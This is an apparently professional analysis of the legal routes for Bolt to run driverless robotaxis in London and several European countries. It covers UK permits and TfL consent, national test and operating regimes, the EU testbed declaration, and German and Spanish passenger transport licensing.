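The special order identifies every car individually, which is manageable for a fleet of 50 but would be tedious for one of 5,000. Authorisation under the full system can cover a whole type of car. Lucid's first Midsize car is also due in the second half of 2027, so Bolt might do better to prepare for the full system than to seek a short pilot permit just before the rules change. The pilot route would still be available if the government falls behind its timetable.

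### What an APS permit covers

The company that provides the passenger service, which in this plan would be Bolt, applies for the permit. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the permit to name the area, the vehicles or kinds of vehicle, the period and any conditions. While Bolt operates within those terms, the law does not treat its cars as taxis, private-hire vehicles or buses. If a car carries a passenger outside the permitted area, the ordinary licensing laws apply again.

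Private-hire cars, which passengers must book in advance, are the closest comparison with Bolt's service. Taxis can also pick people up in the street.

The application is free during the pilot period. Bolt would have to show its accounts, describe its depots and staff training, and explain how it would deal with complaints, breakdowns and passengers who threaten one another. If it used a contractor for remote support or cleaning, it would remain responsible for the service.

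Permits can legally last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). A holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. If it applies in that window and DVSA decides late, the permit stays valid until the decision or the five-year limit. With a 12-month permit, Bolt would have to start preparing its renewal almost as soon as the service opened.

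Accessibility is the only passenger issue on which the Act sets specific requirements. When deciding whether to grant a permit, the minister must consider how far it would improve understanding of older and disabled passengers' needs. Each permit must also require its holder to publish reports on what it does for these passengers and how it protects passengers generally. The Act does not specify what the reports must contain. People who responded to the government's consultation suggested including waiting times, the share of journeys by disabled passengers, and how often automatic ramps work.

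The Act does not require every car to be wheelchair-accessible, but Bolt still has to plan for wheelchair users because a local authority can refuse consent to a service that disabled people cannot use. An authority could easily object to an electric SUV with no ramp and no driver to help. Bolt could offer separate wheelchair-accessible vehicles through the same app, but it would need enough of them to keep waiting times similar to those for its other cars.

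### Who must consent

For a service like Bolt's, the government needs the consent of every taxi and private-hire licensing authority in whose area the cars would carry passengers. TfL is the licensing authority for all of London. The boroughs manage many local streets but do not have a veto. DVSA must, however, consult the emergency services and any boroughs it considers likely to be substantially affected.

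DVSA sends the authority a written request, and the authority has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't reply in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, it legally counts as having agreed. It can answer only yes or no to the application as submitted, so Bolt has to settle questions such as pick-up points and the number of cars beforehand, and those talks have no time limit.

The Act does not list the grounds for refusal. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, suggests that they consider local transport policy, cars cruising without passengers, parking, and support for accessibility. Under the guidance, they need not assess whether the car can drive itself, since VCA does that. Developers asked the government to specify which grounds would be unreasonable, but the Department for Transport replied that the Act gives it no power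 to do so. Like any public decision, an authority's decision must still be lawful, fair and reasonable.

The need for consent also limits growth, because DVSA would have to ask TfL again if Bolt wanted to add cars to a permit. A permit can describe a kind of vehicle, so Bolt could request a high maximum at the start, but TfL would have good reason to prefer a small number until it had seen the service.

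London is simple in one respect, because a single authority covers about nine million people. In Greater Manchester, ten councils license private-hire cars, and a service across the whole area would need the consent of all ten. One refusal would block the permit as proposed. Bolt could apply to operate only where councils agreed, but passengers would find it hard to understand why the car stopped at a boundary they could not see.

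Airport trips are awkward for the same reason. A London-licensed private-hire driver can take a passenger to Gatwick, which lies outside London, but a driverless car would need consent from the licensing authorities along the route, even those whose areas it only drove through. The government does not expect pilot schemes to cross licensing boundaries.

In Scotland and Wales, the devolved governments grant permits for services that resemble taxis or private hire, so Bolt would have to approach ministers in Edinburgh and Cardiff separately. These services also need local consent, but the guidance for English authorities does not apply. The UK minister decides on permits for bus-like services throughout Great Britain, and TfL must also consent to those in London.

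### Where the London projects stand

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, have the most visible service. Transport for London (TfL) granted their cars private-hire licences in the summer (Ingham, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, 2026). The service opened to the public on 3 September with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026).

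The companies did not use the new permit. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that private-hire law requires a human in the car, and that no one had used the driverless route by early September. In the government's terms, the service is a trial, although anyone can book it.

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it wanted to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Uber and Lyft have announced plans to test cars from the Chinese company Baidu there. All of them need consent from Transport for London (TfL) before they can carry paying passengers in driverless cars.

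TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but had given no publication date by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wrote that several companies hoped to launch passenger services by the end of the year. A month earlier, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) had reported that this would not happen, blaming infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall.

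Kersley's forecast looks right. If DVSA asked TfL for consent on Monday 7 December, TfL could take until 17 January to reply. It could answer sooner, but it is unlikely to hurry its first decision because it has not yet published its criteria.

### What Bolt's existing licences are worth

Bolt takes bookings in London under a private-hire operator's licence. London's private-hire law also requires separate licences for each car and each driver, which Bolt's drivers normally hold themselves. An operator's licence alone does not let Bolt send out a car without a licensed driver, even if the car can drive itself.

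The existing licences would let Bolt copy what Uber and Wayve have done. Once Lucid had British approval for the car, Bolt could license a small fleet with TfL, carry paying passengers and employ licensed drivers to supervise the software. This would give Nvidia evidence about London traffic and let TfL see the service before it had to decide on a driverless one. Bolt could instead seek an APS permit for the trial. The safety drivers would still need a taxi or private-hire driver's licence, but the licence could come from another area.

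Bolt's operator's licence would count only as evidence in an application to run the driverless service. DVSA considers an applicant's experience of running passenger services and any licence that an authority has suspended or changed, so a clean record in London would help.

Under the full system, Bolt would probably be both the permit holder and the licensed operator. The self-driving entity is harder to choose. The government expects it to be the developer of the driving system or the vehicle manufacturer, here Nvidia or Lucid. Nvidia can correct the software, but it sells to many carmakers and may not want to answer for every car that uses it. Lucid knows how the software works with its brakes and sensors, and would probably already have signed the EU application. But it has lost money for years and would have to satisfy the minister that its finances are sound.

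There is no authorised self-driving entity during the pilot period. Bolt and its partners would instead take on wider duties under the special order and the permit, including software updates, maintenance and response to faults. Before anyone applies, they should agree in their contracts who is responsible for each duty.

If TfL refused consent, DVSA would have to end the application. The Act provides no appeal against the refusal. Bolt could use TfL's complaints procedure or ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but a court would not normally give consent in TfL's place. Changing the service and applying again would be more practical.

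Bolt could meanwhile continue its ordinary business and use Lucid cars with human drivers. It could also try a city with a more willing council. But London is one of the world's largest ride-hailing markets, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). A refusal there would remove much of the reason to prepare a British version of the car.

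### Suspension, fines and investigations

The government can already change, suspend or withdraw an APS permit. Its grounds include a breach of a permit condition, serious or repeated traffic offences, serious safety concerns and an unacceptable delay to an emergency crew. DVSA normally gives the company and the local authority notice and invites their comments. In an urgent case, it can suspend the permit first and invite comments afterwards.

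DVSA can act against a permit if the applicant made a "statement of expectation" that has not come true. If Bolt's application promised that passengers would never wait more than ten minutes for remote help, Bolt could put its permit at risk by missing that figure.

DVSA cannot yet fine a company for breaching its permit. The Department for Transport plans to introduce these penalties with the rest of the Act. Until then, the police and local authorities enforce traffic law as usual, and a parking fine would go to Bolt if it was the car's registered keeper. VCA can also revoke the special order if the companies break its conditions.

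Bolt would have to report collisions, injuries, fires and other critical incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. It would also have to hand over data and cooperate with investigators.

Under the full system, the minister could suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence, or while investigating a suspected one. Since an authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, a suspension over a serious fault could stop every Bolt car in the country at once. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also provides for fines, orders to put things right and searches of company premises under a warrant. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is an offence, for which senior managers can be personally liable. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents and report their findings.

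The Act also restricts advertising by reserving certain terms for authorised vehicles. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, advises companies to reword anything that suggests a driver may lawfully stop paying attention. Lucid would have to be careful with its wording when selling its "eyes-on" assistance to private buyers in Britain while Bolt promotes driverless rides in the same model.

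### Objections and the government's answers

The London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's crowded and irregular streets. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the companies' claims. The government answers that VCA will assess each system independently before it carries anyone. This assessment should identify a car that cannot handle a London junction, but it cannot show how often a rare failure will occur, so the committee has good reason to want a small start and published data.

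An emergency services representative told the government that robotaxis abroad had obstructed fire stations and interfered with incidents, and wanted talks with emergency services to be compulsory. The government encourages applicants to hold these talks early but does not require them, although DVSA must consult the services affected. After the consultation, the government made one change to the draft regulations, which allows emergency crews to also receive information that is not about safety.

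Part of the taxi trade objects that drivers and operators pay for their licences while large technology companies will get their first permits free. More people opposed the free permits than supported them, by 58 to 51. The government says it does not yet know what the scheme costs to run and will consult on fees later. That is a fair reason not to charge for a short pilot, but Bolt should include a fee in any budget for a larger fleet.

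Jobs are the bigger worry. Private-hire drivers told the committee they were desperate about their livelihoods, and the committee wants TfL to seek a fair transition and money to support it. The government replied that pilots are too small to affect many existing drivers, and that driverless services will need people to maintain cars and help passengers. The small size of pilots does not help Bolt, whose plan makes sense only if the fleet becomes large. TfL may well ask what would happen to the drivers who now earn their living through Bolt's app.

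There is also a dispute about who should control permits. The committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL, which already licenses taxis and private hire. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, supports this. At present TfL can refuse a new service, but it can only ask DVSA to suspend one that is causing trouble.

Developers prefer a single national procedure because they cannot design a different car or software for each city. They also want an independent appeal, since DVSA now reviews its own decisions when an applicant objects. The government considers internal review sufficient for the first services and will reconsider this after the pilots. It has no plans to change the consent requirement, so Bolt should open talks with TfL well before Lucid has a British car to show.

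## Choosing among the other European countries

A country with a large taxi market can be a poor place to start if its law allows only tests. Bolt plans to start in Spain, followed by Germany and France, but Spain's traffic authority has so far authorised robotaxis only for tests. Europe's first passenger rides in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat took place in Croatia, which Bolt has not named as an early market for its Lucid cars.

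### Six questions to ask about a country

Governments and companies use words like "authorised" and "operating permit" loosely. Six questions help an operator find out what a permission is worth:

1. May the car drive with nobody inside? Many permits for "autonomous" cars still require an employee on board.
2. May it carry passengers who pay? A country can allow empty cars on the road and passengers in supervised cars without allowing the two together.
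3. Who authorises it? One national office is usually quicker to deal with than a ministry, a region and a road owner in turn.
4. For how long? Bolt cannot sensibly build a depot for a permit that ends in a year.
5. For how many vehicles? Test permits often list the cars.
6. Does somebody have to supervise the cars remotely?

For a fleet of 25,000, the fourth and fifth questions matter most. A country that offers a two-year permit for 20 driverless cars is a good place to gather evidence, but Bolt would need 1,250 such permits to run its planned fleet.

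### Why EU approval leaves these questions open

EU approval gets the car registered, but driverless operation remains a matter of national traffic law.

International law supports this division. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. For decades, this made it doubtful whether a member country could allow driverless cars at all. Since July 2022, Article 34bis of the convention has treated the requirement as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and any international vehicle rules that apply there. The system must also comply with the country's legislation on operation.

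In an EU country, Lucid's approval could meet much of the first condition. The second requires legislation that only the national parliament or government can adopt, and Article 34bis does not oblige them to adopt it.

The article also has effect only in the territory of the country whose rules apply. Strasbourg and the German town of Kehl face each other across the Rhine. If Bolt had an approved operating area in Kehl, its car would still need permission under French law to cross the bridge into Strasbourg, even with the same software and EU certificate.

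Spain is a special case because it signed the Vienna Convention in 1968 without ratifying it and long relied on the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. This makes no practical difference to Bolt, since Spanish law decides what may happen in Madrid.

### Seven countries compared

| Country | Nobody in the car | Paying passengers | Who authorises | Limits on time and fleet | Remote supervision |
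|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Yes, in tests on one route | Yes with an operator on board; driverless rides are still tests | National authorities | Not announced | Not announced |
| France | Yes, on set routes or in set zones | Yes, within an organised transport service | The service's organiser, after an independent safety opinion | No national limit on fleet size | Trained and authorised staff must carry out any remote intervention |
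| Switzerland | Yes, on approved routes | Yes, with the usual transport licences | The canton for the route, federal authorities for the vehicle | Set case by case | Required |
| Spain | Yes, in the last test phase | Not yet in the robotaxi programmes | DGT, the national traffic authority | Each permit states the number of cars | Required in the last test phase |
| Netherlands | Yes, in experiments | Only within an experiment | The infrastructure ministry, with RDW | Set in the permit | Required when nobody is on board |
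| Estonia | Yes, in tests | Only within a test | The transport administration | Set case by case | Required when nobody is on board |
| Norway | Yes, in tests | Only within a test | The public roads administration | Set in the permit | Set in the permit |

France has the most useful law for a company that wants to operate there permanently. An ordinance of April 2021 and a decree of June 2021 created a permanent system for automated road transport, which took effect in September 2022. The applicant proves safety in three stages. It files the design of the vehicles and their technical equipment, then a preliminary safety case for a particular route or zone, and finally, after trials there, a full safety case for the service. An independent body approved by the state gives an opinion on these files. The organiser of the service then decides whether to open it, supervised by a state technical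 office that also oversees ski lifts and trams.

The French system does not restrict a service to a list of 20 cars, as a test permit does, so a service could grow within its zone. But France designed the system mainly with shuttles and other services ordered by a public transport authority in mind, and Bolt wants to run a private service that passengers book through an app. Before it invests in a French safety case, Bolt should ask the transport ministry whether that service qualifies and who would count as its organiser. If the organiser had to be a local transport authority, Bolt would need a public partner in each French city it served.

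Switzerland's rules are similarly permanent. Since March 2025 a federal ordinance has allowed driverless vehicles on routes that a canton has approved, if an operator in a control centre monitors them. A Swiss fleet would not count towards the EU's annual limit on registrations. But the market is small, and Bolt would have to persuade the cantons one by one, much as it must persuade the states in Germany.

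### Spain and the countries that allow only tests

Spain's law is less advanced than Bolt's choice of Madrid might suggest. The DGT runs a test programme, ES-AV, with controlled, extensive and pre-deployment phases. In the last phase, a remote safety operator is compulsory but one on board is optional, according to *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (Luis A., 2026). A company can therefore test without an operator in the car. German test permits do not allow this, so Spain is the better of the two for learning how passengers and other drivers react to a driverless car.

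By 22 October the DGT's public register listed two robotaxi authorisations, neither of them for Bolt. One covers 16 Waymo cars and the other 20 cars from Avomo, the autonomous vehicle division of the Spanish fleet operator Moove Cars, which works with Uber and the Chinese developer WeRide.

The Avomo permit shows why the six questions are useful. The partners announced it on 10 September as Spain's first national operating permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles. Luis A. explains that it lets them map streets, validate routes and test their readiness, with a specialist on board at the start. They hoped to begin commercial service by the end of 2026, subject to further operational and regulatory steps. Waymo announced its Madrid plans on 20 October. Its employees will first drive Jaguars by hand in Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe, and the company wants to offer its first rides in 2027.

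Spain's programme can support a convincing trial, but Bolt would need a more lasting legal basis to run thousands of cars. Bolt has to judge whether Spain will provide one by the time the company's Midsize fleet is ready. Two competitors with more experience are also counting on Spain to do so, which is mildly encouraging because they will press for the same law.

The Dutch rules are more restrictive in principle. A 2019 law on self-driving experiments allows a car with nobody inside if a person outside it can act as the driver. RDW assesses the application, and the ministry attaches conditions to the permit. An operator can run a pilot under this law but would need new legislation to turn it into an ordinary service. RDW's experience still makes the Netherlands a strong candidate for Lucid's EU vehicle approval, even if Bolt launches the service elsewhere.

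Estonia, Bolt's home country, has allowed tests on public roads since 2017, with a responsible person either in the car or at a distance. Norway has had a law for tests since 2018. Both countries are helpful to developers, and Bolt could test in snow in Norway, but their markets are too small to absorb much of a 25,000-car fleet, even if they passed permanent laws. Portugal's law on road tests took effect only in 2026, and several companies have since asked its transport institute for preliminary meetings, according to Xinhua's *Portugal to join EU cross-border autonomous vehicle testing network* (2026).

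### How Zagreb got its driverless rides

Three companies run the Zagreb service. Pony.ai supplies the driving system, the Croatian company Verne manages the cars and local operations, and Uber provides customers through its app. The photograph in Popa's *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (2026) shows an Arcfox Alpha T5, a Chinese electric model, in Verne's livery.

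The service went through three stages in about five months.

| Date in 2026 | What began | Who was in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Commercial rides | A trained operator |
| 19 August | Bookings through Uber in key areas, including the city centre | A safety operator |
| 10 September (announced) | Test rides on a 22 km route | Nobody in the driver's seat |

Uber's app began offering self-driving rides in Zagreb in August, with an operator still on board, as Popa reported in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (2026). AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026) describes this as the first time people in a European city could book a self-driving car through the app. The driver's seat became empty in September, although Browning's September article on the Lucid plan dates the first fully driverless public rides to August.

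Those September rides link Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. The companies said they held every approval they needed to *test* autonomous cars with passengers on public roads, according to Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*. This phase is not yet commercial, according to the Croatian report *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje robotaksijem u Zagrebu* (2026). So in September Zagreb had a commercial service with operators and a driverless service in testing, and the companies intended to extend the driverless service to the whole area of the commercial one.

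Sia gives no fleet size, but the mileage suggests a small one. The cars covered a little over 200,000 km between early April and 10 September, or about 1,300 km a day. If each car drove 150 km a day, nine cars would have been enough. Uber and Pony.ai have agreed on more than 2,000 vehicles for Europe, a fleet that would run into the same EU registration limit as Bolt's.

At an average of 20 km/h, the cars had driven for about 10,000 hours, mostly with an operator on board. That is far too little driving to show statistically that the system is safe. Pony.ai's stronger evidence comes from China, where it runs fully driverless commercial services in four cities. Worldwide, it has driven more than 40 million km without a safety operator, or about two million hours at the same average speed. The Croatian authorities presumably had to judge how much of that experience applies to Zagreb.

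Croatia's speed is encouraging for Bolt. With a mature driving system, a local operator and a willing government, the service there went from supervised commercial rides to operating with nobody in the driver's seat in five months. Lucid and Nvidia do not yet have a mature driving system, and Croatia's permission covers only Pony.ai's system and applies only in Croatia. Bolt has a partnership with Pony.ai in Luxembourg, which may well lead to its first driverless ride.

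### Bolt's own trials

On 26 November 2026 Bolt announced that five cars with Pony.ai's driving system were operating on public roads in Luxembourg, in the communes of Bissen and Niederanven. They run under a national scientific permit from the Ministry of Mobility and Public Works, with a trained safety operator in each car, according to Browning's *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* (2026). The public cannot book rides. A passenger service would need a later phase agreed with the authorities, and Bolt has given no date for it.

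This is Bolt's most advanced project in Europe, but it scores low on the six questions. Somebody must be in the car, Bolt may not charge passengers, and the fleet has only a few cars. Bolt launched the programme in June as a one-year trial and may later extend it to Luxembourg City with up to 30 robotaxis, according to *Bolt pokrenuo jednogodišnje testiranje autonomnih robotaksija u Luksemburgu* (2026), which cites the broadcaster RTL. Charlotte Eisner, who leads commercialisation in Bolt's autonomous driving unit, has said that Bolt plans to operate without drivers in Luxembourg in 2027, subject to approval. She added that Bolt could move faster in other markets, but did not name them.

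The trial is more useful than its size suggests because Bolt is learning to do the operator's job, which means managing the cars, connecting them to its app and dealing with a ministry. Most of that experience will carry over to a Lucid fleet, but the safety evidence will not.

Madrid comes next, where Bolt will use Lucid cars and Nvidia's software. Logistikauudised's *Bolt viib kevadel esimesed isejuhtivad autod Madridi* (2026) says the first cars will be on the streets in spring 2027, before the Midsize model is due to go into production. The programme should raise few legal difficulties while employees drive the cars by hand to collect data, but Bolt will need a place in ES-AV once the software begins to steer.

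Bolt also plans a pilot in the Helsinki region in 2027. The pilot has the support of the cities of Helsinki, Espoo and Vantaa, the regional transport authority HSL and the traffic management company Fintraffic, as Browning reported in *Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027* (2026). The proposed area covers central Helsinki, the corridor to the airport and ring roads in Espoo and Vantaa. The partners still need approval from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Bolt declined to say who would supply the cars or the driving system, how many cars there would be or who would pay.

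Finland would be a harder test of the Lucid plan than Madrid. Snow hides lane markings and can cover sensors, and ice lengthens braking distances, so an operational design domain (ODD) that Lucid wrote for Spain would exclude much of a Finnish winter. Bolt has not explained how it will assess the cars on snow or ice. If it uses Pony.ai's system in Helsinki, as it does in Luxembourg, Lucid will learn little from the pilot about how its own car performs in the cold.

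### The declaration on cross-border testbeds

Governments know that separate national permits slow companies down. At a meeting of transport ministers in Luxembourg on 8 June 2026, a group of EU countries signed a joint declaration of intent on large-scale cross-border testbeds. These would be stretches of road and parts of cities in several countries where companies can test automated vehicles under coordinated rules. Germany, France and Luxembourg wrote the draft, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026).

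Eighteen countries almost certainly signed that day. The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) gives that figure, and it matches the list of countries in Shipeedy's *EU Takes Joint Step for Cross-Border Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which includes Croatia, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Electrive and Agence Europe's *Seventeen EU countries sign joint declaration to create testing platforms* (2026) give 17.

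Reports of the total also differ for September. Xinhua expected Portugal, Slovakia and Norway to bring it to 21, but Spain had also signed shortly before them, making it 22. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) gives 22. Norway is the only one of the 22 outside the EU. At that point, the member states Bulgaria, Denmark, Latvia, Malta, Romania and Slovenia had not signed.

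The signatories intend to work on common approval principles and coordinated permit procedures, based on particular uses of the vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Member states back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). Xinhua describes a more ambitious aim, a zone where vehicles cross borders without separate authorisation in each country. The Council of the EU (2026) more cautiously calls the declaration a first milestone and a framework for cooperation.

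The declaration is not binding, and Bolt cannot use it in place of a national permit from, for example, the DGT or a French transport authority. It also does not lift the EU registration limit or set conditions for paid rides. To send a test car from Luxembourg to the German city of Trier, Bolt would still have to meet both countries' requirements.

The declaration might still help Bolt in a few years. If the signatories agree on one application form, one format for safety evidence and one way to report incidents, a second country could review Bolt's file faster than the first. The declaration's two priority fields are freight trucks and public transport, according to ETP Logistics' *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). A private robotaxi service fits only loosely under public transport. Bolt's Helsinki project would fit better, because its partners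 want the cars to take people to railway stations. The European Commission (2026) says its separate initiative for cities also builds on the declaration.

### Seven countries ask for common rules

Estonia, Austria, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain have gone further and called on the Commission to harmonise the rules for autonomous vehicles, as 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026) reported on 1 December. All of them except Latvia had already signed the testbed declaration.

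The group matters to Bolt because it includes the company's home country, the country where Bolt wants to start and the home of RDW. But its seven members have only about a fifth of the EU's population, far too little to win a vote among governments. Germany and France are not members, and they already have permanent national laws that they would have to adapt to a common system. Spain, Estonia and the Netherlands have yet to write such laws and could adopt an EU regime instead.

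Only the Commission can formally propose such legislation. The quickest opportunity is probably the vehicle omnibus, which includes draft rules on mutual recognition. A separate law on driverless operation would take longer, because the Commission would have to draft it and Parliament and the governments would then have to agree. Bolt is unlikely to be able to use such a law before the end of the decade.

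### One EU regime or national control

The industry's case for a single regime is about scale. The VDA (2026), the German car industry association, wants one European framework for approval, testing and operation, with more mutual recognition. It argues that Europe must avoid isolated national solutions for Level 4 vehicles. If Bolt ran one control room in Tallinn for cars in ten countries, ten authorities could each ask how many cars one person watches, what happens when the connection drops and what training the staff have. Germany would also want supervisors with particular technical qualifications, which another country might consider unnecessary. Little of this repeated work would make passengers safer, because the room and the people in it would be the same.

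The case for national control is stronger than the industry tends to admit. Drivers, road layouts and enforcement differ between countries, and a system that copes with Madrid's roundabouts may do badly among Amsterdam's cyclists. The police and fire services that deal with a stranded robotaxi answer to national and local governments, and voters will blame ministers for a fatal crash. National laws also let one country try something before the others are ready. Croatia would probably still be waiting to allow robotaxis in Zagreb if it had needed the agreement of 26 other governments.

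Relying on a single approval can also spread one authority's mistake to other countries. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to giving Tesla EU-wide clearance on the basis of one national approval. The objection is stronger for driverless services, because nobody is in the car to correct an error that the first authority missed.

The EU already accepts this risk for brakes, airbags and steering, and it lets other countries intervene when a car proves dangerous. It has also harmonised driving licences, so it can set common rules on traffic matters. The disagreement is mostly about which parts of driverless operation can be tested with the same result everywhere, as brakes can, and which depend on the place.

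Transport ministers meeting in Dublin in September were largely positive about automated driving and stressed cross-border coordination, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls for Coordinated Approach to Automated Driving at EU Meeting* (2026). Luxembourg's minister, Yuriko Backes, warned against relying on autonomous vehicles alone to make roads safer.

Countries could sensibly accept each other's audits of the operator, including its control room, staff training and data systems, just as they accept a vehicle approval. Each country would keep the right to choose the roads, add conditions for local traffic and suspend a service immediately. Bolt would then have to prove its general competence only once. It would still need to do substantial work to show that it was fit to operate in each city, but that work would be limited to local differences.

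Bolt can do without such a reform for the first few years. While the EU registration limit lasts, ten cities in three or four countries could have room for every Lucid robotaxi Bolt is allowed to add. Bolt would do better to choose those countries carefully than to get test permits in many countries. It would be worth starting legal inquiries early in France, where the law is permanent. Spain is a reasonable place to test while Bolt waits to see whether a permanent law follows. Differences between countries will become expensive when the registration limit ends and Bolt wants to add several thousand cars a year.

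## Getting city permissions and passenger transport licences

A car that is fully approved to drive itself in Munich may still not be allowed to carry paying passengers. Governments license passenger transport separately because they want to know who is selling the rides, whether that company is reliable and solvent, and, in many cities, how many cars it runs. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) lists the passenger transport licence as a separate requirement for a commercial service in Germany.

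Most of the rules are written for a human driver who holds their own licence. In France and Spain, the name of the passenger transport licence refers to the driver. Most EU countries have nothing comparable to the British permit for driverless services.

### From platform to transport company

In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of a long dispute over whether a company that connects passengers with independent drivers, as Bolt mostly does now, sells transport or only runs an app. An association of Barcelona taxi drivers had sued Uber over UberPop, which let unlicensed drivers carry passengers in their own cars. The Court held in Case C-434/15 that Uber was providing a transport service. The drivers depended on the app to find passengers, and Uber had a decisive influence on how they worked, since it set at least the maximum fare, collected the money and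 could exclude drivers.

In 2020 the Court reached the opposite result for Star Taxi App, a Romanian company that put passengers in touch with licensed taxis. The company did not set the fares or control the cars, so it was providing an online service.

Ride-hailing companies have long argued about whether they count as transport companies. If Bolt owns its driverless cars, sets the fares and runs the control room, it could not dispute that it is one.

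Germany's Passenger Transport Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Personenbeförderungsgesetz (PBefG)* (1961), makes a similar distinction. The company that carries the passengers needs a licence, but a platform that only arranges rides does not. The licensed company must run the service in its own name, under its own responsibility and for its own account. It also needs approval for every expansion or substantial change of the business, so a licence for 50 cars would not let Bolt add another 450 later.

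Owning the fleet would also concentrate Bolt's risk. When an authority withdraws the licence of a small hire-car firm that drives for Bolt, Bolt loses a few cars. If Bolt held the licence itself and the authority found Bolt unreliable, its whole local fleet would have to stop operating.

The Uber ruling also means that Bolt cannot obtain a licence in Estonia and use it in Madrid, because transport is outside the EU's general freedom to provide services across borders. Bolt has to establish itself in each country under that country's rules. But EU law protects the freedom of establishment, so a country needs a good reason to restrict it.

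### Could Bolt license 500 cars today?

The table considers only the passenger transport licence and assumes that Lucid and Bolt already have the other approvals.

| City | Closest licence | Who decides | 500 cars with drivers | 500 cars without drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, Berlin | Hire car | The city of Munich; in Berlin the state licensing office, LABO | Yes, with a proper base | Possibly, depending on how bookings reach the cars |
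| Madrid | Hire car with driver | The regional government | Only with licences that already exist | No |
| Barcelona | Hire car with driver | The Catalan and metropolitan authorities | Very unlikely | No |
| Paris | Hire car with driver | A national register, and the police prefect for drivers' cards | Yes | No, but another legal form may be open |

A hire car here means one that passengers book in advance together with its driver, like a private-hire car in London.

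### Munich and Berlin

The PBefG offers Bolt four categories. The two for shared rides date from a reform that took effect in August 2021, according to *Evaluation des Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Personenbeförderungsrechts* (2025), a study by the federal road research institute (BASt).

| Category | How passengers use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi (section 47) | At a rank, in the street or by booking | Official fares, a duty to carry passengers, possible limit on numbers |
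| Hire car (section 49) | By booking the whole car | Bookings through the company's base, return to base, possible minimum fares |
| Pooled service (section 50) | By booking a ride that others may share | A required share of pooled trips, minimum fares, possible limit on numbers |
| On-demand public transport (section 44) | By booking, as part of the local network | Fares and service tied to public transport |

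With a taxi licence, Bolt could use taxi ranks and, where the signs allow it, bus lanes, but it would have to accept passengers for any trip within an area that the authority defines. A robotaxi can go only where its ADS works and the state has approved its operation. If the authority's area included an airport that the car was not allowed to reach, Bolt would break the taxi rules every time it refused an airport passenger. The authority can also refuse new taxi licences if more cars would threaten the local taxi trade.

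A Munich taxi company has nevertheless ordered 500 robotaxis, as Herger reported in *Münchner Taxifirma bestellt 500 Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo is probably preparing to start in Berlin as well as Munich, and has teamed up with the insurer Allianz, according to ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026). Bolt would therefore probably not be the only applicant asking these two cities how a driverless car fits the PBefG.

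The hire-car category is closest to what Bolt does now, and the law does not limit the number of hire cars. The financial test is easy to pass. A company must show €2,250 in capital for the first car and €1,250 for each further one. For 500 cars, that comes to €626,000, far less than the cars would cost.

Two rules that separate hire cars from taxis cause the difficulty. A hire car may only carry out bookings that the company has received at its base. After each trip it must return there at once, unless it has received another booking before the trip, during it or on the drive back. Stadt Bielefeld's *Hinweise für den Verkehr mit Mietwagen* also reminds local firms that they must hire out the whole car rather than single seats.

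A Bavarian case suggests how these rules might apply to an automated fleet. In *Widerruf der Genehmigung für den Verkehr mit Mietwagen* (2026), the state's higher administrative court (VGH München) upheld the immediate withdrawal of a firm's licences for eight cars. The firm had not handed over its booking data, and the city believed bookings went straight from Uber's platform to the drivers. Data for one day showed 50 breaches of the return duty in 175 trips. The firm then suggested that equipment at its base, which an employee switched on each morning, forwarded the bookings automatically. The court said this would not be enough either, because nobody at the base was involved in passing on the bookings.

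Bolt's robotaxis would presumably work just this way, with a server sending each booking to the nearest suitable car. Bolt could argue that the rule exists to stop drivers from picking up work like taxi drivers, and that a driverless car is controlled centrally anyway. The court's reasoning allows for this argument, since the court wants the base to direct the cars. But the court also considers where a message actually arrives, and a data centre in another country is not the company's base in Munich.

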